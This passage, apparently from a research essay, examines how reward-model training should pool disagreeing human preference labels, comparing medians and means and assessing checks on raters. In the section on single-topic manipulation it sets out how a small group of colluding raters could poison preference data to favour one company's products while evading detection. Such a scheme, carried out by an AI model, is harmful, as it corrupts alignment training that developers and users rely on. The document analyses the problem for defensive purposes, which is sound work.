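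Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove a general version in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*. If two situations produce the same anonymous binary labels, any test to tell them apart has at least a 50% chance of error in one of them. Their paper is about why honest people disagree, but the same reasoning applies to manipulators. The first three rows of the table are its extreme cases for an evenly split pair, and the fourth adds some liars.

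| Why the pair splits 50–50 | Two different raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, disagrees | Raters who would decline to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between A and B | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A, half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, but the form demands one | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Half always choose A, half always choose B, and some of B's supporters are lying | 50% | 0% | 0% |

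Ordinary labels provide only the first column of percentages. Asking people twice and letting them decline to answer can distinguish the first three explanations, but it can't distinguish consistent lying from lasting honest disagreement.

Robustness theorems avoid this problem by assuming a limit on how much honest participants differ. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023), which concerns training across unreliable computers, states that no meaningful guarantee is possible without such a limit. Karimireddy and colleagues found a partial exception in that setting. If a single model can fit all the honest computers' data, their updates converge during training, and an attacker's updates stand out. This exception does not cover two raters who want opposite answers to the same prompt, because no single model can fit both raters' labels.

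### The case for a median

An analyst who can't identify the manipulators still has to decide how much influence each person gets. In a letter about estimates by ballot, Galton (1907) argued for the median because a majority of voters would reject any other value as too high or too low. One of his examples, according to the biography *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, was a jury setting damages. If eleven jurors propose $10,000 and one proposes $1 million, the average is $92,500, which all but one consider far too high. The average "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness," a phrase quoted in the biography's chapter *Statistical Investigations*.

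A median also removes much of the reason to exaggerate. If the median is 0, a rater who honestly favors 1 gains nothing by giving 3, since either score counts as one vote above the median. Under a mean, the 3 counts three times as much. In the earlier example, 70% of raters give 1 and 30% give −3, for a mean of −0.2. If the majority learned how the developer combines scores and all gave 3, the mean would rise to 1.2. It would then reflect little more than how many raters were on each side, which a vote could have measured without rewarding exaggeration. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove strategyproofness theorems that extend this protection to a median over reward models, though using that median lowers average welfare.

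The median of means offers less protection than a plain median. A rater who gives 3 instead of 1 raises the average of a block of ten by 0.2 points, which can change the result if that block's average is near the middle.

### The case for a mean

The same 70–30 split can also be a reason to use the mean. Suppose the majority slightly prefer one answer for its casual tone, while the minority strongly object to it because it leaves out a safety warning. The median favors the majority's choice, but the mean favors the answer with the warning. If a score of 3 reflects the same strength of preference for every rater, choosing by the mean also maximizes the raters' total satisfaction.

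Galton's objection to the mean is weaker here than for a jury, because a short rating scale limits how far each extreme rater can move the mean. If everyone in the majority gives at least 1 and the lowest possible rating is −3, the minority must make up more than 25% of the raters to turn the mean negative.

A dissenter may also be the only rater who noticed a mistake in an answer. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that errors in the answers played a part in 14% of the MultiPref disagreements they classified and 24% of those from HelpSteer2. They note that such errors can be hard to detect.

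Some experimental evidence from outside preference data favors the mean. In the digit-recognition test by Karimireddy and colleagues, the median did much worse than the mean even with no corrupted computers, because the resulting model had learned only the two or three most common digits. When every computer held a similar mix of digits, the median did almost as well as the mean.

Current practice follows neither principle exactly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares Bradley-Terry training on pooled labels to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by their average position on people's lists. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. If every pair gets equally many labels, B wins 70% of its comparisons and A wins 60%, so B receives the highest score even though most raters prefer A to B. Without C in the data, A would win.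 A manipulator could therefore change the result without giving any false labels, by influencing which answers developers compare.

All of these rules also represent only the people who did the rating. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors don't give society's preferences, whichever rule is used to pool them.

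### Why honest raters disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that dissent in preference data is often sincere. In 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, each answer had at least one rater who significantly preferred it.

To find out why, they read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes, such as verbosity, formatting and unclear prompts. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset, with moderate agreement (Cohen's kappa was just under 0.6). Taste or unclear prompts influenced more than 75% of the disagreements.

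This makes sincere disagreement the more plausible explanation for most split pairs, but it can't rule out manipulation on any one of them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues inferred the causes of disagreement from the prompts and answers. If a rater clicked at random, or was paid to favor long answers, a pair with one long and one short answer could still be classified under "verbosity".

They also tested how reward models treat disputed pairs. One model, which they trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores, gave the following average gaps between the two answers on a five-point scale:

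| Pairs in the test set | Average gap in predicted score |
|---|---|
| Raters agree on the better answer | 1.57 |
| Raters prefer different answers | 1.22 |
| Raters significantly prefer different answers | 1.34 |
| Most raters call it a tie | 0.86 |

The model was nearly as decisive on the most disputed pairs as on the agreed ones. Training on every rater's label separately didn't solve the problem. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had more success with a model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. It was 16 percentage points more likely to rank a random disputed pair as more contentious than a random agreed one. A developer could use such a model to find the pairs that need a closer look, though it wouldn't show whether the dissenters were honest.

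Later work also suggests that disagreement isn't just noise. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites earlier research on a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, in which disagreement persisted as researchers collected more ratings. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* uses the HateXplain dataset, whose raters highlighted the words that justified their labels. On posts that raters disagreed about, a noticeable number of rater pairs had highlighted exactly the same words but chosen different labels, which inattention is unlikely to explain. The dataset has three raters per post and no information about their backgrounds, so it can't show whether culture or personal interpretation made the difference.

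### What happens when unreliable raters are removed

A developer might try to avoid the problem by keeping only the most consistent raters. Ghafouri and colleagues tested how this affects harm judgments in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be to fulfill various requests.

They had three language models sort the requests into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and kept only the themes on which all three agreed. For each rater with at least five scores in a theme, they calculated

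inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance of equally many scores drawn at random from the same rater.

A ratio well below 1 means that a person scores requests on the same theme alike.

Less consistent raters tended to give lower harm scores (the correlation between inconsistency and average score was −0.65). The more consistent half scored 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half, so keeping only the consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points if both halves gave equally many scores. A developer who removed inconsistent raters to reduce noise would therefore also get a stricter model, which fits with the finding that filtering reversed 18.6% of majority verdicts.

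It isn't clear that the removed raters are less reliable, because the ratio doesn't compare a person's repeated answers to the same question. Someone who gives 90 to every request about self-harm counts as consistent, while someone who gives 10 to a question about warning signs and 95 to a request for methods counts as inconsistent, though the second person may be reading more carefully. The lenient raters might be the ones who draw more distinctions.

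The ratios also formed a continuum, with no natural cutoff between good and bad raters. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by consistency would improve a reward model.

### Manipulation on a single topic

A rater who lies about only one subject can have an ordinary record on other subjects. Suppose 1% of MultiPref's pairs, about 105, concern one company's products, and six colluders supply three of the four labels on each pair. Each colluder gives about 52 false labels out of 225 and labels the rest honestly.

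If the colluders landed in six of the nine rater-wise blocks from the earlier MultiPref example, each would shift a block's average by at most 1.1 percentage points. Even a modest correlation between a rater's labels (ρ = 0.05) produces block noise of about 2.5 points, so these shifts would not look unusual. But on the company's products, the colluders would outvote the honest fourth rater on every pair, and that rater would look like the outlier.

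Taking a separate median for each topic wouldn't help, because six of the nine blocks would be contaminated. Using more blocks wouldn't help either when colluders supply three-quarters of the labels.

Random assignment, where the topic allows it, is a much better defense, because six people out of 189 would then provide only about 3% of the labels on the topic.

An analyst could also search for topics on which some raters behave unusually, but a search through 100 topics at the usual 5% threshold would flag about five by chance. Even a real cluster of unusual raters could be honest. Nurses, for example, might disagree with everyone else only on medical answers, and their labels may be the most valuable in the dataset.

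Earlier experiments found that preference training is vulnerable to deliberately altered labels and that existing defenses offer limited protection (reviewed in Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025, *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*).

### Evidence from outside the labels

Developers can't tell who is honest from the labels alone, so they need other information about the raters. The available checks test for different things, and a determined manipulator can pass most of them.

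**Questions with known answers** catch people who aren't reading. Someone who guesses on five binary questions has a 3% chance of getting them all right. But strategic raters will answer correctly unless the questions concern the topic they want to influence, and contested topics have few answers that everyone accepts. If the developer uses majority opinion as the answer key, the check penalizes the honest minority. Passing also doesn't prove that a rater has settled opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks.

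**Repeated items** measure how much of the disagreement lasts. Saravanan and colleagues show that

lasting disagreement = 2 × (rate at which different raters disagree − rate at which one rater disagrees with themselves),

on a scale from 0 to 1. If different raters disagree on 30% of labels and individuals contradict themselves on 10%, the result is 0.4.

In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues could reliably distinguish noise, lasting disagreement and lack of preference by combining 512 ordinary labels per pair with up to 64 repeats and 64 labels from people who were free to decline. Their formal guarantee would require about 9,000 people to answer twice for 95% confidence on a single pair under the same conditions. With three to five raters per pair, a developer could estimate lasting disagreement only across many pairs at once.

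Repeated items are also good at exposing raters who have no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM in which a rater scored the same exchange twice and the scores differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 25 showed no real preference, 14 were judgments the rater had made up on the spot, and only one reflected a genuine but unsettled view. However, repeated items don't catch a colluder who follows a fixed rule.

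Identity checks can show whether 100 dissenting accounts belong to 100 people. This helps separate manipulators from honest minorities, because one person with 100 accounts isn't a minority of 10%. Fake accounts can be a huge problem on open platforms, and Allouah and colleagues mention that Facebook removed 15 billion of them in two years. But a coalition of real people would pass the checks, and strict checks may drive away honest people who don't want to identify themselves.

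Background information about raters can help separate random errors from differences between groups. Standard reliability models assume one right answer per item, so they count a minority's shared view as error. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) instead allows each group its own right answer and estimates how often each rater guesses rather than giving their group's answer.

NUTMEG was tested on 150 simulated raters, a fifth of them in a minority group, with five labels on each of 500 items. As the groups disagreed on more items, standard methods remained accurate for the majority but got steadily worse for the minority. NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' answers. Its estimates of each rater's reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a similar model that ignores groups.

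NUTMEG was still less accurate for the minority, partly because few minority raters judged each item. With five raters drawn at random, about a third of items would have no minority rater, and another 41% would have only one. The simulated spammers also chose labels at random. But real colluders could all claim to belong to a small group and outvote its honest members, and NUTMEG would treat their false labels as the group's sincere opinion.

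Of these checks, only **written reasons** bear directly on why someone chose an answer. Ivey and colleagues point to earlier work that used raters' explanations to separate mistakes from valid disagreement, though collecting and evaluating them takes extra effort. Chatbots have also made plausible explanations easy to fake. A reason is most useful when it includes a claim that someone else can check, such as that one answer gives the wrong dose of a drug. A rater who only dislikes an answer's tone has no such claim to offer, and a manipulator can always give the same reason.
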